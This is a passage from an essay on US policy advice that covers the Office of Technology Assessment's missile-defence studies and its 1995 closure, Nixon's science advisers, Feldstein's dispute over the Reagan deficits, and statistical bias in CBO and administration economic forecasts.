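OTA's reports generally set out several policy options, with the arguments for each, and recommended none of them. One leading congressman complained that he needed strategic advice and was getting a list. The polygraph study was definite about the facts. Richard Sclove, who wrote a later study of technology assessment for the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, argued that OTA's approach obscured the value judgments in how a study is framed. Even the use of the word "significant" in the polygraph finding depends partly on how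 many innocent people one is willing to see fail the test.

The office could publish its reports unless national security laws prevented it or the board used an exemption in the freedom of information law. The committee that requested a study therefore could not suppress unwelcome findings on its own, the way the head of the Medicare agency suppressed Richard Foster's estimate in 2003.

### The missile-defence reports

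In 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shield the country from ballistic missiles. OTA first responded in April 1984 with a background paper by Ashton Carter, a physicist working under contract. Carter examined whether lasers and other beam weapons in space could shoot down missiles heading for the United States. He concluded that such a defence was very unlikely to work as advertised, and that neither the public nor policymakers should count on it.

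The White House and the Pentagon protested. The Heritage Foundation accused at least one OTA division of caring more about discrediting the missile-defence programme than about objective analysis, and said Carter had disclosed highly sensitive information. Experts from the programme and from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, questioned his technical accuracy. Gibbons asked three analysts to review the paper. They praised it and advised him not to withdraw it. According to the Congressional Research Service, Heritage described all three as unsympathetic to strategic defence.

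Neither set of reviewers settles the matter, because the programme's own experts had an interest in its survival, which was Bartlett's complaint in 1963, and Gibbons had chosen his reviewers himself. The critics had a stronger case on procedure. Carter's paper had not gone through the usual advisory panel, and Heritage was especially concerned about work that the board had neither requested nor reviewed. Carter had also gone beyond engineering, since whether a small chance of success justifies a large programme depends on how much a partial defence is worth. OTA normally left such judgments to Congress.

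A second report, in 1985, was more thorough and more cautious, but it still offered supporters little hope. The third, in 1988, ran to about 900 pages in its classified version and concluded that a defence could at best destroy "a modest fraction" of incoming Soviet missiles. Democrats used it to argue for scaling back the programme. That year the Republican senator Jesse Helms called OTA's work on the subject "pernicious and distorted" and said the office had been obsessed with proving Reagan wrong. Rush Holt, a Democratic congressman, later defended the office, saying that it could see the technology would not work as claimed and said so.

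Better procedure did not win over the programme's supporters. They may have rejected a sound finding because they disliked it, or they may have been right that OTA's staff shared a prejudice that no panel corrected. No Soviet attack took place, so events did not settle the technical dispute. The office's other work is some evidence against a consistent partisan bias, since its reports on industrial policy annoyed Republicans and its reports on deregulation annoyed Democrats.

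### The closure

In 1994 Republicans won control of both chambers for the first time in forty years, having promised to cut Congress's own spending. OTA's budget was then about $22 million a year. Congress had capped its permanent staff at 143, but the total was closer to 200 with contractors. The American Institute of Physics's *Pessimistic Outlook for Office of Technology Assessment* (1995) put the whole legislative budget at $2.4 billion and the Senate leaders' target for cuts at $200 million. Closing OTA would provide about a ninth of those cuts.

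The bipartisan board could do little to help the office. The Speaker of the House appointed half its members, and the House never formally filled its seats in 1995, so the senators acted as the board until the office closed.

The House spending bill contained no money for OTA. Vic Fazio, a Democrat, proposed an amendment to save the agency, and Amo Houghton, a Republican, changed the amendment to give OTA $15 million and move it into the Congressional Research Service. AIP's *Office of Technology Assessment Survives First Vote* (1995) describes what happened next.

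| Date in 1995 | Chamber | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 June | House | Adopt Houghton's version of the amendment | Passed, 228–201 |
| 21 June | House | Add the amendment to the bill | Failed, 213–214 |
| 22 June | House | Vote again on adding it | Passed, 220–204 |
| 20 July | Senate | Set aside a similar attempt to save OTA's functions | Passed, 54–45 |

Democrats protested that the chair had ended the second House vote while two of their members were in the chamber trying to vote. Republican leaders agreed to cancel the result. About thirty Republicans then helped pass the amendment, even though Ron Packard, the Republican in charge of the bill, had told the House that Speaker Newt Gingrich strongly opposed it. The Congressional Research Service says the amendment did not pass, but the Congressional Record (1995) lists the 220 members who voted for it.

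The Senate vote was decisive. Sternberg reported in *Congressional Decision To Disband OTA Prompts Dire Warnings From Supporters* that negotiators from the two chambers agreed on 27 July to end OTA's funding. The office closed on 29 September.

### Why neutrality did not save it

Many Republicans believed that OTA used its reputation for objectivity to promote liberal policies. Keiper found that they rarely said so in public, but that they were still bitter about missile defence and a few remembered the Kennedy affair. A few conservatives had tried to end the office's funding in 1993, before their party controlled either chamber. Hostility helps to explain why Republican leaders chose this office to close, but not all Republicans shared it, as the thirty Republican votes for the office show. Packard himself said that OTA had done a good job and employed solid professionals.

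Cutting the agency's budget was mainly symbolic, since the federal government was spending about $1.5 trillion a year. By closing an entire agency, Republicans showed that they would cut Congress's own budget before anyone else's, but they got little credit for it. According to Bimber, the press tended to treat the closure either as short-sighted or as the loss of another congressional perk, like free ice deliveries.

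OTA's reports typically took 18 to 24 months, and Robert Walker, the Republican chairman of the House Science Committee, said they often arrived after Congress had made its decision. Former staff replied that they worked on long-term problems, which would come before Congress again. The delays probably lost the office some support, but they do not explain its closure well, because Republicans proposed to rely partly on the National Academies, whose reports often took longer.

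Packard's main public argument was that OTA duplicated the work of GAO and the Congressional Research Service. In the Senate debate, one senator said that an OTA report on estimates of national health spending had little to do with technology (Congressional Record, 1995). He had a point about that report, but the other agencies could not easily have taken over the rest of OTA's work. The Senate's own spending committee warned that merging OTA into the Congressional Research Service would substantially harm the Service, because their purposes and methods were so different. Within six years, Congress was asking GAO to develop the capacity that Packard's argument had implied it already had.

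Bimber's explanation is that OTA was useful to everyone but had few committed defenders, and that it had a less formal role in lawmaking than its sister agencies. Its dependence on committee chairs made the shortage of defenders worse. Democrats controlled the House for all but the last months of OTA's existence, so almost no House Republican had been able to request a study without going through a Democratic chair or the board. The many new members elected in 1992 and 1994 had barely heard of the office.

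The House debates of 22 June 1995 showed the importance of a formal role. Immediately after voting on OTA, the House debated giving CBO an extra $1.1 million. A new law required CBO to estimate the costs that bills would impose on state and local governments, and members would be able to object formally if an estimate exceeded $50 million. William Clinger, the Republican who proposed the money, said the law's credibility depended on accurate estimates. Republicans needed CBO's figures to make their own reform work, but they could pass any bill without a report from OTA.

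The votes were close enough for several of these explanations to have mattered. The motion to set aside the rescue attempt would have failed if five of the senators who supported it had voted against it. Republican hostility and the search for a symbolic cut made the office a target, and its lack of committed supporters made it hard to defend.

OTA's history shows that a balanced board and careful procedures are not enough to keep an office open. Neutrality may still have helped, because OTA outlasted the missile-defence dispute and six years of Republican control of the Senate in the 1980s. A more partisan office might have closed sooner. CBO's survival suggests that a formal role protects an office better than a good reputation does, but the two offices differed in subject matter and speed, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause.

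### Successors and attempts at revival

Congress at first turned more often to the National Academies, but its use of them soon fell back to earlier levels. Academy panels usually have to agree on a recommendation. OTA's last director, Roger Herdman, who later worked at the Academies, told Keiper that organisers sometimes chose panels to avoid conflicting views. Money for a study that Congress orders also tends to pass through an executive agency, which may oppose the study and delay the funds.

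In 2001 Congress told GAO to spend up to $500,000 on a trial technology assessment. GAO studied the use of biometrics, such as fingerprint recognition, for border control and consulted 35 outside experts. It published 16 technology assessments between 2002 and April 2020, fewer than OTA's usual output for a single year, though it also did other technical work for Congress.

Attempts to reopen OTA began in 2001 with a bill from Rush Holt that attracted 87 co-sponsors. AIP's *House Rejects Rep. Holt Amendment to Establish OTA-Capability* (2004) reported that the House voted 115 to 252 against his plan for a substitute that would replace some of the lost expertise. A 2016 proposal to spend $2.5 million on reopening OTA lost by 179 votes to 223. In 2019 the House approved $6 million for the same purpose, but the final spending law left it out. Congress never repealed the 1972 act, so it could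 in principle reopen the office just by funding it.

Two matching bills from 2019, one by a Democrat in the House and one by a Republican in the Senate, were meant to correct the old weaknesses. They would have let any member request a study, allowed staff to share preliminary findings, and had party leaders on both sides appoint board members jointly. Neither bill had left committee by April 2020. A review that Congress had ordered from the National Academy of Public Administration recommended expanding GAO's work instead. Michael McCord, a member of the review's panel, said that 25 years of refusals raised serious doubts about whether Congress would sustain a revived office.

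GAO created a Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team in January 2019, with 49 staff and plans to grow to between 100 and 140. The team belongs to an audit agency with a single head, the Comptroller General, and has no bipartisan board of its own. Critics have said that its reports contain fewer policy options than OTA's did and that it lacks OTA's in-house expertise. The team also gives Congress quicker help, including more than 90 technical consultations in 2024, according to GAO's *Fiscal Year 2026 Budget Request*.

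The team's future has looked uncertain since then. *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress*, by CSRL, an advocacy group that wants OTA restored, warned that budget cuts could eliminate GAO's technology assessment work. In April 2026, GAO's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) still listed science and technology among its main areas of work. GAO asked for $860 million, 5.9 per cent more than in the current year, but expected to employ 10.2 per cent fewer people than at the end of fiscal year 2024. Those figures cover the whole agency, so the science team's share of the reduction is unclear.

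## Advisers who answer to a president

A president who tires of an adviser can stop listening, whereas OTA's opponents needed votes in Congress to close it. He usually hears the advice in private, and he risks little by keeping it secret, because outsiders often don't know what the adviser said.

Douglas Holtz-Eakin moved directly from the president's Council of Economic Advisers (CEA) to the head of CBO in 2003. In Statecraft's *How to Forecast the American Budget*, he says that people in the White House, OMB or CEA have only one objective, to implement the president's agenda, while CBO gives Congress information without trying to achieve a policy goal. Most Democrats in Congress expected him to be a "Republican hack", and he says he had to prove otherwise through the quality of the work. Any former CBO director would want to seem impartial, but his account of the two jobs fits Bimber's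 view that an adviser's position shapes his conduct.

A president may want an adviser to help persuade other people as well as to give frank advice in private, and most of the trouble comes from the persuading.

### From the Bureau of the Budget to OMB

Franklin Roosevelt kept these two kinds of help apart. James Rowe, one of his personal aides, said his own job was to look after the president, while the Bureau of the Budget's was to protect the presidency. In *OMB*, a much older study than his 2022 one, Pfiffner writes that Roosevelt wanted detached appraisals of the departments' plans and of his and his associates' own bright ideas. Harry Truman asked the bureau for its "best professional analysis" and said he would make the political judgment himself.

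Later presidents found the bureau unhelpful. Lyndon Johnson spent most of a year badgering his budget director to assign five good people to find out what the agencies were about to do, and never got what he wanted. Some of the bureau's career officials agreed with the criticism. A 1959 self-assessment found strong support among them for putting political appointees into lower management posts, and staff complained in a 1967 paper that the bureau had almost nobody "who read the signals".

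Richard Nixon acted on the complaint in 1970, when he turned the bureau into OMB. Until then most deputy directors had come from the career ranks, as had most of the four or five assistant directors under Eisenhower. Nixon put political appointees, called program associate directors, in charge of the divisions that examine agencies' budgets. By the 1980s between thirty and forty of OMB's some 600 positions were noncareer, and about twelve of those were in the line of command. Though few, these appointees now stood between the career examiners and the president. Hugh Heclo described the accompanying change in OMB's work as a shift "from wholesaling advice to the Presidency and towards retailing policy to outsiders".

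Under Truman, the professional analysis reached the White House before anyone adjusted it for politics. Once appointees ran the divisions, they could adjust it before it got there, and the president might never see the original. One career official told an interviewer that most of the appointees left within two years and had no patience with the history of an issue.

OMB's career staff also became more involved in selling the president's policies. In the early 1980s Reagan's first budget director, David Stockman, expected them to help negotiate with Congress, which their predecessors had carefully avoided. Under a later director, James Miller, they helped write newspaper articles and prepared more than fifty documents about wasteful spending by Congress. Sam Hughes, who had run the bureau's review of legislation from 1958 to 1965, said people had come to see OMB as a political tool. Hughes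 was comparing it with his own era. Congress also had other reasons for distrust, including Nixon's refusal to spend money it had appropriated and a run of optimistic forecasts.

Some of the veterans did not object. Dale McOmber, a former assistant director, thought OMB's new role required political sensitivity at lower levels of the organisation, and Jimmy Carter's budget director, James McIntyre, wanted even more appointees. They had a reasonable case, since a president who bargains with Congress every week needs staff to help him. But when the same staff produce estimates and promote the president's policies, Congress has trouble telling whether it is getting analysis or advocacy.

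### Nixon and his scientists

Eisenhower created the President's Science Advisory Committee in 1957, a month after the Soviet Union launched its first satellite. According to *Summary of Science Advisory Organizations*, an appendix to the 1974 book *Advice and Dissent* by the physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel, eighteen scientists and engineers met in Washington for two days a month, and several hundred others sat on specialised panels. Their main purpose was to check the sometimes self-serving recommendations that agencies sent to the White House. Eisenhower's second science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, recalled in The Harvard Crimson's *Presidential Advisors* that in the early years they fought the Pentagon over its weapons proposals, but only in secret.

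The supersonic transport, an airliner that Boeing was designing with federal money, made the disagreements public. *The Supersonic Transport*, a chapter of Primack and von Hippel's book, recounts the project's history. When John Kennedy proposed the project in 1963, he named three dangers that might justify changing or ending it: technical failure, poor economics, and sonic booms that the public would not tolerate. By 1969 the design weighed 750,000 pounds, more than twice the original target, and its expected boom had also grown. The government had already tested weaker booms over Oklahoma City, eight times a day for five months, and only 73 per cent of the residents it polled thought they could learn to live with them.

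Nixon ordered two reviews in 1969. A committee of senior officials received very unfavourable reports from its own panels. A group of outside experts under Richard Garwin, a physicist on the science committee, recommended that the government end the contracts. That September Nixon decided to go ahead, saying he wanted the United States to continue to lead the world in air transport. His administration tried to keep both reviews confidential. Congressman Henry Reuss got the officials' papers released, but Garwin's report stayed secret until long after the dispute ended.

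Nixon was entitled to value national prestige more highly than his experts did, but his officials' public defence of the decision is harder to excuse. William Magruder, who ran the programme, said there was no evidence that the aircraft was likely to do significant environmental harm, and called this the "considered opinion of the scientific authorities" who had advised the government. But a government panel had concluded that a very high percentage of the people affected would find the sonic booms intolerable.

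Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, had also opposed the project in private. A year later he told a congressman, "I am a soldier", and said he would support the president's decision. He also wrote to Reuss that it would be unfortunate to leave the impression that Garwin's report was highly critical of the project.

Several congressional committees invited Garwin to testify after DuBridge mentioned the report in public. Garwin explained that whenever Boeing missed its targets, the aviation agency had issued easier ones. He also calculated that the aircraft would make as much noise at take-off as fifty jumbo jets. In December 1970 the Senate voted 52 to 41 against further funding, and the project ended four months later. Other opponents also contributed to its defeat. A citizens' group had been campaigning against sonic booms since 1967, well-known economists opposed the subsidy, and environmentalists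 had made the aircraft an issue in the 1970 elections.

Edward David wrote in *Advice for President Richard Nixon* (2005) that Garwin's testimony "infuriated the White House staff". David had replaced DuBridge in September 1970 and campaigned for the aircraft. Thirty-five years later he misremembered the Senate vote as a one-vote defeat, but he had worked with the people whose anger he described.

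Officials provoked the scientists by claiming their support on missile defence. Nixon announced the Safeguard missile defence system in March 1969, and the Pentagon consulted the science committee three days later. Almost all of its members thought the plan made no sense. The administration asked them to keep that view to themselves, while offering senators the one member who would give the plan a limited endorsement. When senators asked which independent experts had taken part in the review, the deputy defence secretary, David Packard, named Wolfgang Panofsky, a physicist who had chaired the committee's panel on strategic weapons. Panofsky, who considered the decision unwise, then testified that he and Packard had met by accident at an airport and talked for about half an hour.

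The following year the Pentagon's research director, John Foster, told senators that a group including opponents of Safeguard had found that the equipment would do the job the Pentagon wanted. Two of the group's members, Sidney Drell and Marvin Goldberger, wrote to the senators that Foster had misrepresented their report. The Pentagon released the report a month later. It showed that the group believed there were more cost-effective ways to defend missile bases and had not agreed on whether Safeguard could protect the population.

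Primack and von Hippel sympathised with the dissenters, but most of this evidence comes from the hearings. In *The Advisor's Dilemma*, they observe that advisers in their case studies directly contradicted officials only when the officials had misquoted them by name. Most of the scientists kept quiet even when they thought the public was being misled.

In the autumn of 1972 the committee met to discuss how to improve its relations with the president, and learned that he was abolishing it. Guyford Stever, who ran the National Science Foundation, arrived late and met the members coming out. One of them told him, "We've been fired," Stever (2002) writes in *Tumult*. On 26 January 1973 the White House announced that it was also closing the science adviser's office and giving some of the adviser's duties to Stever, according to Physics Today's *White House science advice rerouted through new channels*.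 Congress could have vetoed the reorganisation but did nothing, and one congressman told Stever he guessed the president could organise his White House any way he wanted.

Stever thinks it simplistic to blame missile defence alone. Since Kennedy's time the National Security Council had taken over many of the military questions that had made the scientists' reputation. The scientists had moved on to subjects such as car emissions, where their analysis was less decisive and the economic stakes were wider. Johnson had already begun to lose confidence in them during the Vietnam War. David adds that the White House staff saw DuBridge as a representative of academic science, and that one aide, Pat Buchanan, objected on political grounds even to inviting distinguished former members to meetings. By 1972 the committee was less useful to the president and more closely associated with his critics,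 and it answered to no one else who could defend it.

### Feldstein and the Reagan deficits

Martin Feldstein argued with his own administration in public and kept his job. A Harvard economist, he became chairman of the CEA in 1982, a year after Reagan's large tax cut. He did not oppose Reagan's general approach, and later wrote about research on how high marginal tax rates harm incentives. But he thought the tax cut had been too big and the government needed more revenue to control its deficits. Financial Advisor's *Supply Side Amnesia*, by one of his former students, describes a "lonely bureaucratic campaign" that James Baker, the White House chief of staff, persuaded others to resist.

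Treasury Secretary Donald Regan argued that reducing the deficit did not require higher taxes and that large deficits would not raise interest rates. Feldstein's Harvard colleagues sided with him in The Harvard Crimson's *Feldstein Involved in Political Battle* (1983). One of them, Lawrence Summers, said the deficit would not fall below $100 billion under any remotely plausible projection unless policy changed.

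The White House publicly ridiculed Feldstein. Its spokesman told reporters that the president and Regan "obviously don't agree" with him, and that he had been left out of that day's economic policy lunch. When told that Feldstein was in fact at the lunch, the spokesman replied, "Maybe he won't make it to dessert," according to Time's *Cheers for a Banner Year*. Reagan later played the incident down. The two sides may have been closer on policy than they sounded, because in December 1983 Regan himself announced that the next budget would propose a tax rise if Congress first cut spending (Fuerbringer, 1983, *Regan Sees Contingency Tax Plan*).

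Feldstein could publish through the CEA's annual report, an outlet Garwin's panel had lacked. On the morning of 2 February 1984 he promoted the report on breakfast television, in a private meeting with about 20 economics reporters, and at a press briefing. Fitzwater (1984) described the briefing in *Feldstein Briefing on Economic Report*, an account Baker had requested. *Time* reported that when senators asked Regan for his opinion of the 343-page report, he replied, "As far as I'm concerned, you can throw it away."

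Feldstein left that July. In *Former CEA Chairman Martin Feldstein*, he attributes his departure to Harvard's two-year limit on professors' leave for government service, rather than to the argument. Having a professorship to return to probably also made it easier for him to speak out. His dissent gave Congress useful information about the deficit, but it didn't win over the president. That December, *Who Needs 'em?* (Koepp, 1984) still described Reagan rebuffing his economists.

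### CEA and CBO on the 2025 tax law

Feldstein was unusual, because CEA's published estimates tend to favour the president's policies. A recent example is its analysis of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's tax and spending law of 2025. In June 2025, before the bill passed, CEA estimated that its tax provisions would make the economy 4.6 to 4.9 per cent larger than CBO had projected in January, with the gain falling to 2.4 to 2.7 per cent in the long run. *Hubris in Scorekeeping*, an essay critical of official budget estimates, reports that CEA expected this growth to produce $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion in extra revenue. That would offset more than half of the revenue CBO expected the law to lose. The essay's figures imply that the law would cost around $4 trillion over ten years, including interest on the extra debt.

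CBO also estimated how the law would affect the economy. CEA expected growth from lower taxes to pay for much of the law, but CBO concluded that the economic effects would make it more expensive. CBO assumed that extra government borrowing would push up interest rates and crowd out private investment, so it expected the costs of borrowing to outweigh any revenue from growth.

Small differences in assumed growth matter a great deal over ten years. By CBO's figures, an extra half a percentage point of growth each year would reduce deficits by about $2 trillion, or about half the cost of the law, even after higher interest payments.

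CEA's estimate was well outside the range of independent ones. The Tax Foundation, the most optimistic of the independent groups, expected a long-run gain of 1.2 per cent. CBO's estimate was also open to question, because CBO was reconsidering how strongly debt affects interest rates within a month of the law's passage. According to the essay, CBO should have warned readers how unsure it was about that part of the model. By October 2026 the law had been in force for only 15 months, too short a time to test a ten-year estimate. Growth depends on many other things, so even a boom would not show that CEA had been right about the tax cuts.

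Democratic presidents' economists have been optimistic too. In 2010 President Obama's CEA projected that the economy of 2020 would be 3.7 per cent larger than CBO expected. In April 2022 President Biden's CEA projected average growth of 2.3 per cent a year over the next decade. A month later, CBO projected 2.0 per cent. These forecasts covered the whole economy, so the gaps are not directly comparable with a dispute about one law. Part of each gap may be legitimate, because CBO assumes that current law continues, while a president's economists may assume that Congress will pass his programme. Still, the economists of three presidents from two parties were all more optimistic than CBO, so their optimism seems to depend more on serving a president than on party.

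### The case for close advisers

These disputes may make private advice look less effective than it is, because its failures are easier to see than its successes. When it works, the president changes his mind and outsiders seldom learn why. In one case that did become known, Kennedy attacked Eisenhower during the 1960 campaign for not deploying a missile defence, but after he won, his science advisers quickly convinced him that the technology was not good enough. He could abandon the idea more easily because they had not embarrassed him in public.

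Confidentiality also lets a president ask naive questions and explore options that would cause an uproar if they leaked. If he expects his advisers to testify against him, he may stop consulting them, as Nixon did.

Close advisers can also learn what is really worrying a president. David recalls that the White House was considering cancelling the last two moon landings, Apollo 16 and 17. He argued that the missions would produce valuable science and that the government had already paid for everything except the fuel. But the president's political staff feared that an accident on Apollo 17 would hurt Nixon just before the 1972 election. David suggested postponing Apollo 17 until December, and both missions went ahead. An outside critic could have made the scientific argument, but would probably not have known about the concern over the election.

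Even Primack and von Hippel's *The Uses and Limitations of Science Advisors* presents the science committee's report on the long-term hazards of pesticides as an example of the advisory system at its best. Stever credits Eisenhower's scientists with helping to create NASA and with improving the country's missiles and submarine defences.

The democratic argument for responsive competence is even stronger, because voters chose the president and his programme, not his advisers. An adviser who loses an argument about a lawful policy and then campaigns against it uses a position the president gave him to obstruct the president's choice. An adviser who cannot in good conscience help carry out the policy can resign.

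Primack and von Hippel reject the idea that a science adviser owes a president the same confidentiality that a lawyer owes a client. They argue that one side would then have nearly all the lawyers. That was a powerful objection in 1974, when OTA had just opened and CBO did not yet exist. It is much weaker on budget questions now, because Congress can get its own estimates from CBO, but it regained some force on technology when OTA closed. Partisan advice to a president is more acceptable when Congress is getting a neutral answer to the same question from someone else.

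They are more persuasive about what is lost when advisers stay silent to protect their influence. They argue that advisers tend to overestimate what they will achieve later. In 1966 a group of leading scientists wrote a secret report arguing that the bombing of North Vietnam was ineffective. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, used it to oppose an increase in the bombing, but he couldn't convince President Johnson. One of the study's leaders resigned from all his advisory posts, saying that he had been a dupe.

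### Loyal advice and distorted analysis

A loyal adviser can take the president's goals as given, look for the best way to achieve them, and keep quiet after losing an argument. He may also campaign for the policy, as long as his listeners know he is campaigning. He distorts the analysis if he changes an estimate because the president wants a different one, or tells the public that experts reached a conclusion they did not.

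DuBridge was being loyal when he called himself a soldier. He went beyond loyalty when he suggested to Reuss that Garwin's report, which recommended cancelling the project, was not highly critical. The CEA's 2025 estimate is harder to classify. Its economists would have distorted the analysis if they privately expected less growth, or if they chose their assumptions to get the answer the White House needed. An optimistic estimate alone doesn't prove that they did either. A better test would be whether they used the same assumptions for a tax cut that the president opposed.

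Private advice becomes a problem when officials present it to the public as neutral fact. A president knows who wrote the advice, what he asked for and what other advisers told him. The public usually knows none of this and sees only what he chooses to release. Suppose four honest panels study an aircraft and only one favors it. If the president publishes that panel's report and keeps the others secret, he misleads Congress even though no analyst has altered a figure.

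Selective publication also ruins the confidentiality that makes private advice valuable. When an official falsely claims an adviser's support in public, the adviser must either let the claim stand or contradict the people he works for. Packard and Foster's statements to the Senate forced Panofsky, Drell and Goldberger to make that choice.

Professional rules have conflicted on when advisers may disclose their findings. The Operations Research Society of America told its members to report a study's results only to the organisation that sponsored it, unless they had permission to share them more widely. Primack and von Hippel wanted advisers to speak out whenever officials misrepresented or suppressed information that the public needed for a debate. Their rule would leave a president with little confidential advice on any controversial subject. A narrower rule would let him keep advice private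 but require him to publish a report, except for genuine military secrets, once his officials cite it in support of a policy. Under that rule, the Pentagon would have had to release the Safeguard report as soon as Foster relied on it, but it waited until two of the report's authors had contradicted him.

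## What budget and economic forecasts reveal about bias

People remember the disputes over the supersonic airliner and missile defence because they ended badly, so they may exaggerate how often a president's advisers mislead the public. Economic forecasts are a fairer sample because OMB, CBO and private economists publish predictions of growth, unemployment and interest rates every year, before anyone knows the outcome. Researchers can then compare several forecasts with the same outcome, including in years when a forecaster did badly.

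The comparison cannot reveal motives. A president's economists who overestimate growth year after year may be trying to please him, or they may believe that his policies will work.

### Error, bias and asymmetric loss

A forecaster's error is the forecast minus the outcome. Suppose growth is 2 per cent every year for four years. Anna forecasts 4, 0, 4 and 0 per cent, so her errors are +2, −2, +2 and −2 percentage points. Ben forecasts 2.5 per cent every year, so his error is always +0.5. Anna has no statistical bias because her errors average zero, while Ben has a bias of +0.5. But Ben is closer every year, and his average absolute error, which ignores the plus and minus signs, is 0.5 percentage points, compared with 2 for Anna.

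A forecaster's statistical bias may come from an old model or bad luck rather than partisanship. The errors are more suspicious if they favor the forecaster's employer and are larger in that direction than the errors of other forecasters who had the same data. Comparing forecasters over the same years also removes much of the effect of luck, because a recession or a pandemic surprises all of them.

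A forecaster may have good reason to bias a forecast in one direction. Suppose Ben thinks growth is equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 3 per cent. His minister must cut popular programmes if the forecast is low, so she penalises him 3 units for each point he underestimates growth and only 1 unit for each point he overestimates it. His average penalty would be 1 unit if he forecast 2 per cent, but 0.75 units, the lowest possible, if he forecast 2.5 per cent.

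Economists call this asymmetric loss. If the penalty per point is u for an underestimate and v for an overestimate, the forecaster does best by choosing the figure that growth has a u/(u + v) chance of falling below. For Ben that chance is three in four. Researchers can also infer the ratio of the penalties from an office's record. If growth falls short of its forecasts three times out of four, the office is behaving as though underestimates were three times as bad for it as overestimates of the same size.

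### Baselines and budget proposals

CBO's baseline projects revenue and spending on the assumption that current laws stay in force. A president's budget projects what would happen if Congress passed the president's proposals. Congress seldom passes them in full, so the eventual deficit is a poor test of the budget's projections.

Suppose a president's budget projects a deficit of $400 billion, counting on $50 billion in revenue from a new fee. Congress rejects the fee, and the deficit turns out to be $470 billion. If the fee would have raised the projected $50 billion, only $20 billion of the $70 billion gap was a forecasting error. But nobody can check the fee estimate because the fee was never collected, and the president's budget office had more reason to inflate that estimate than any other.

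Baselines are easier to evaluate because analysts can adjust them for laws that Congress passes later. CBO (2026) made this adjustment when it reviewed its projections for fiscal year 2025. Revenue was $334 billion, or 6 per cent, higher than CBO had projected in June 2024, about the same as its average error since 1983. Spending was 2 per cent higher than projected, compared with an average error of 3 per cent.

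More than a third of the revenue missing from CBO's projection came from customs duties, because President Trump raised tariffs in 2025. Under a long-standing agreement with the congressional budget committees, CBO does not try to predict policy changes that an administration has not officially announced. Excluding customs duties, the deficit was $95 billion smaller than CBO had projected, or 0.3 per cent of GDP. CBO's average error over the previous forty years was 1.1 per cent.

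CBO made the June projection before the 2024 election. It updated the projection in January 2025, when it knew who had won, and the new figure, again excluding customs duties, was only $13 billion too low. One year's result is weak evidence about neutrality, but there is no sign here that CBO tried to make federal finances under the new president look bad.

CBO's critics object more to its estimates for individual bills than to its baselines. *Scoring the Score Keepers* (2026), from the spending-transparency group Open the Books, reviews those estimates. According to The Washington Stand, a conservative outlet, the group accepts that CBO's routine forecasts have generally been accurate but calls CBO "wildly incorrect" on major and ideologically important policies. A good baseline record does not answer that criticism. CBO's adjusted projections include its estimates for new laws, but they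 combine errors in those estimates with errors about everything else. A fair test would cover every large bill, including the ones CBO got right. Even that test would be limited, because nobody can observe what the budget would have looked like without a bill that became law.

### Forty years of economic forecasts

OMB, the Council of Economic Advisers and the Treasury jointly produce the administration's economic forecast, which many studies call OMB's. CBO (2023) compared both that forecast and its own with the Blue Chip consensus, an average of about 50 private forecasts. The consensus is a demanding benchmark. The Congressional Research Service used it for a similar comparison in *Economic Forecasts and the Budget* because an average should be at least as accurate as about half the forecasts in it.

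These are the average errors in five-year forecasts, in percentage points. The forecasts date from 1979 or the early 1980s to 2018.

| Quantity | CBO | Administration | Blue Chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real growth per year | +0.2 | +0.5 | +0.1 |
| Unemployment rate | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| Consumer price inflation | +0.2 | +0.1 | +0.3 |
| Interest rate on 10-year government debt | +0.9 | +0.5 | +1.0 |

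In five-year forecasts, administrations overestimated growth by an average of half a percentage point a year. After five years, that makes the projected economy about 2.5 per cent larger than the real one, compared with about 1 per cent for CBO. In two-year forecasts, the administrations' bias was 0.3 points and CBO's was close to zero. The difference in accuracy was smaller, with an average absolute error in five-year growth forecasts of 1.0 points for administrations and 0.8 for CBO.

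The administration's interest rate forecasts were less biased than those of the other two forecasters. All three failed to foresee how far rates would fall over these decades, but administrations on average expected lower rates than the others did. Those lower forecasts also made the president's budget look better, because they reduced the projected cost of government debt. They were not more accurate, however, because the administration's errors on the 10-year rate were more scattered. Its average absolute error was 1.1 percentage points, compared with 1.0 for CBO.

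Because all the forecasters were predicting the same outcomes, the differences between their average errors show how far apart their forecasts were on average. CBO reports ten measures at the five-year horizon. On nine of them, the administration's forecasts leaned towards a smaller deficit than CBO's did. On the tenth, wages as a share of output, the two had the same average error. All nine differences are in the direction a president would prefer, though some are only a tenth of a point and the measures overlap, since faster growth usually means lower unemployment.

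Part of the gap on growth may again reflect the administration's assumption that Congress will pass the president's programme. That assumption need not be dishonest, but it makes the forecast less useful for predicting what will happen, because Congress often, and foreseeably, refuses to pass a president's programme.

CBO was evaluating its own forecasts here, although it has published the data. It has not always claimed to be more accurate than administrations. CBO (2013) called its own forecasts, the administration's and Blue Chip's "comparable in quality", and CBO repeated that judgment in 2017. In the 2023 review, it said that its forecasts tended to be more accurate than the administration's. CBO (2025) also compares its forecasts with the Survey of Professional Forecasters, and the White House's *Analytical Perspectives* (2026), which accompanies the president's budget, compares the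 administration's forecasts with those of CBO and Blue Chip.

*Forecast Bias of Government Agencies* (Krol 2014), a study by an outside economist, estimated how unequally each forecaster would have to weigh overestimates and underestimates to explain its growth forecasts. It found that OMB overestimated growth by 5 per cent at two years and by 14 per cent at five, while CBO and Blue Chip underestimated it. If growth averages 2.5 per cent a year, an overestimate of 14 per cent is about a third of a percentage point, which is not far from the half point in CBO's table. CBO's later figures show that it slightly overestimated growth at five years, so the direction of its small bias is uncertain. In both sources, administrations are more optimistic than CBO.

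Krol attributes OMB's optimism to political pressure. But he infers a forecaster's losses from its errors, so his method would produce the same result for an office that feared the president and one that had too much faith in his policies. He also acknowledges that most earlier studies found similar biases across the agencies. He thinks those studies wrongly assumed that overestimates and underestimates are equally harmful to a forecaster.

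His explanation of CBO's behaviour, as the Japanese economics blog himaginary summarises it, is close to Bimber's. CBO answers to members of both parties, so it has less to lose than OMB from forecasting objectively. A CBO forecast close to the private consensus is easy to defend in Congress, while one far from it would look partisan. This gives CBO a reason to be neutral, but also a reason to follow private forecasters. CBO's and Blue Chip's forecasts of 10-year interest rates were wrong by almost the same amount and in the same direction.

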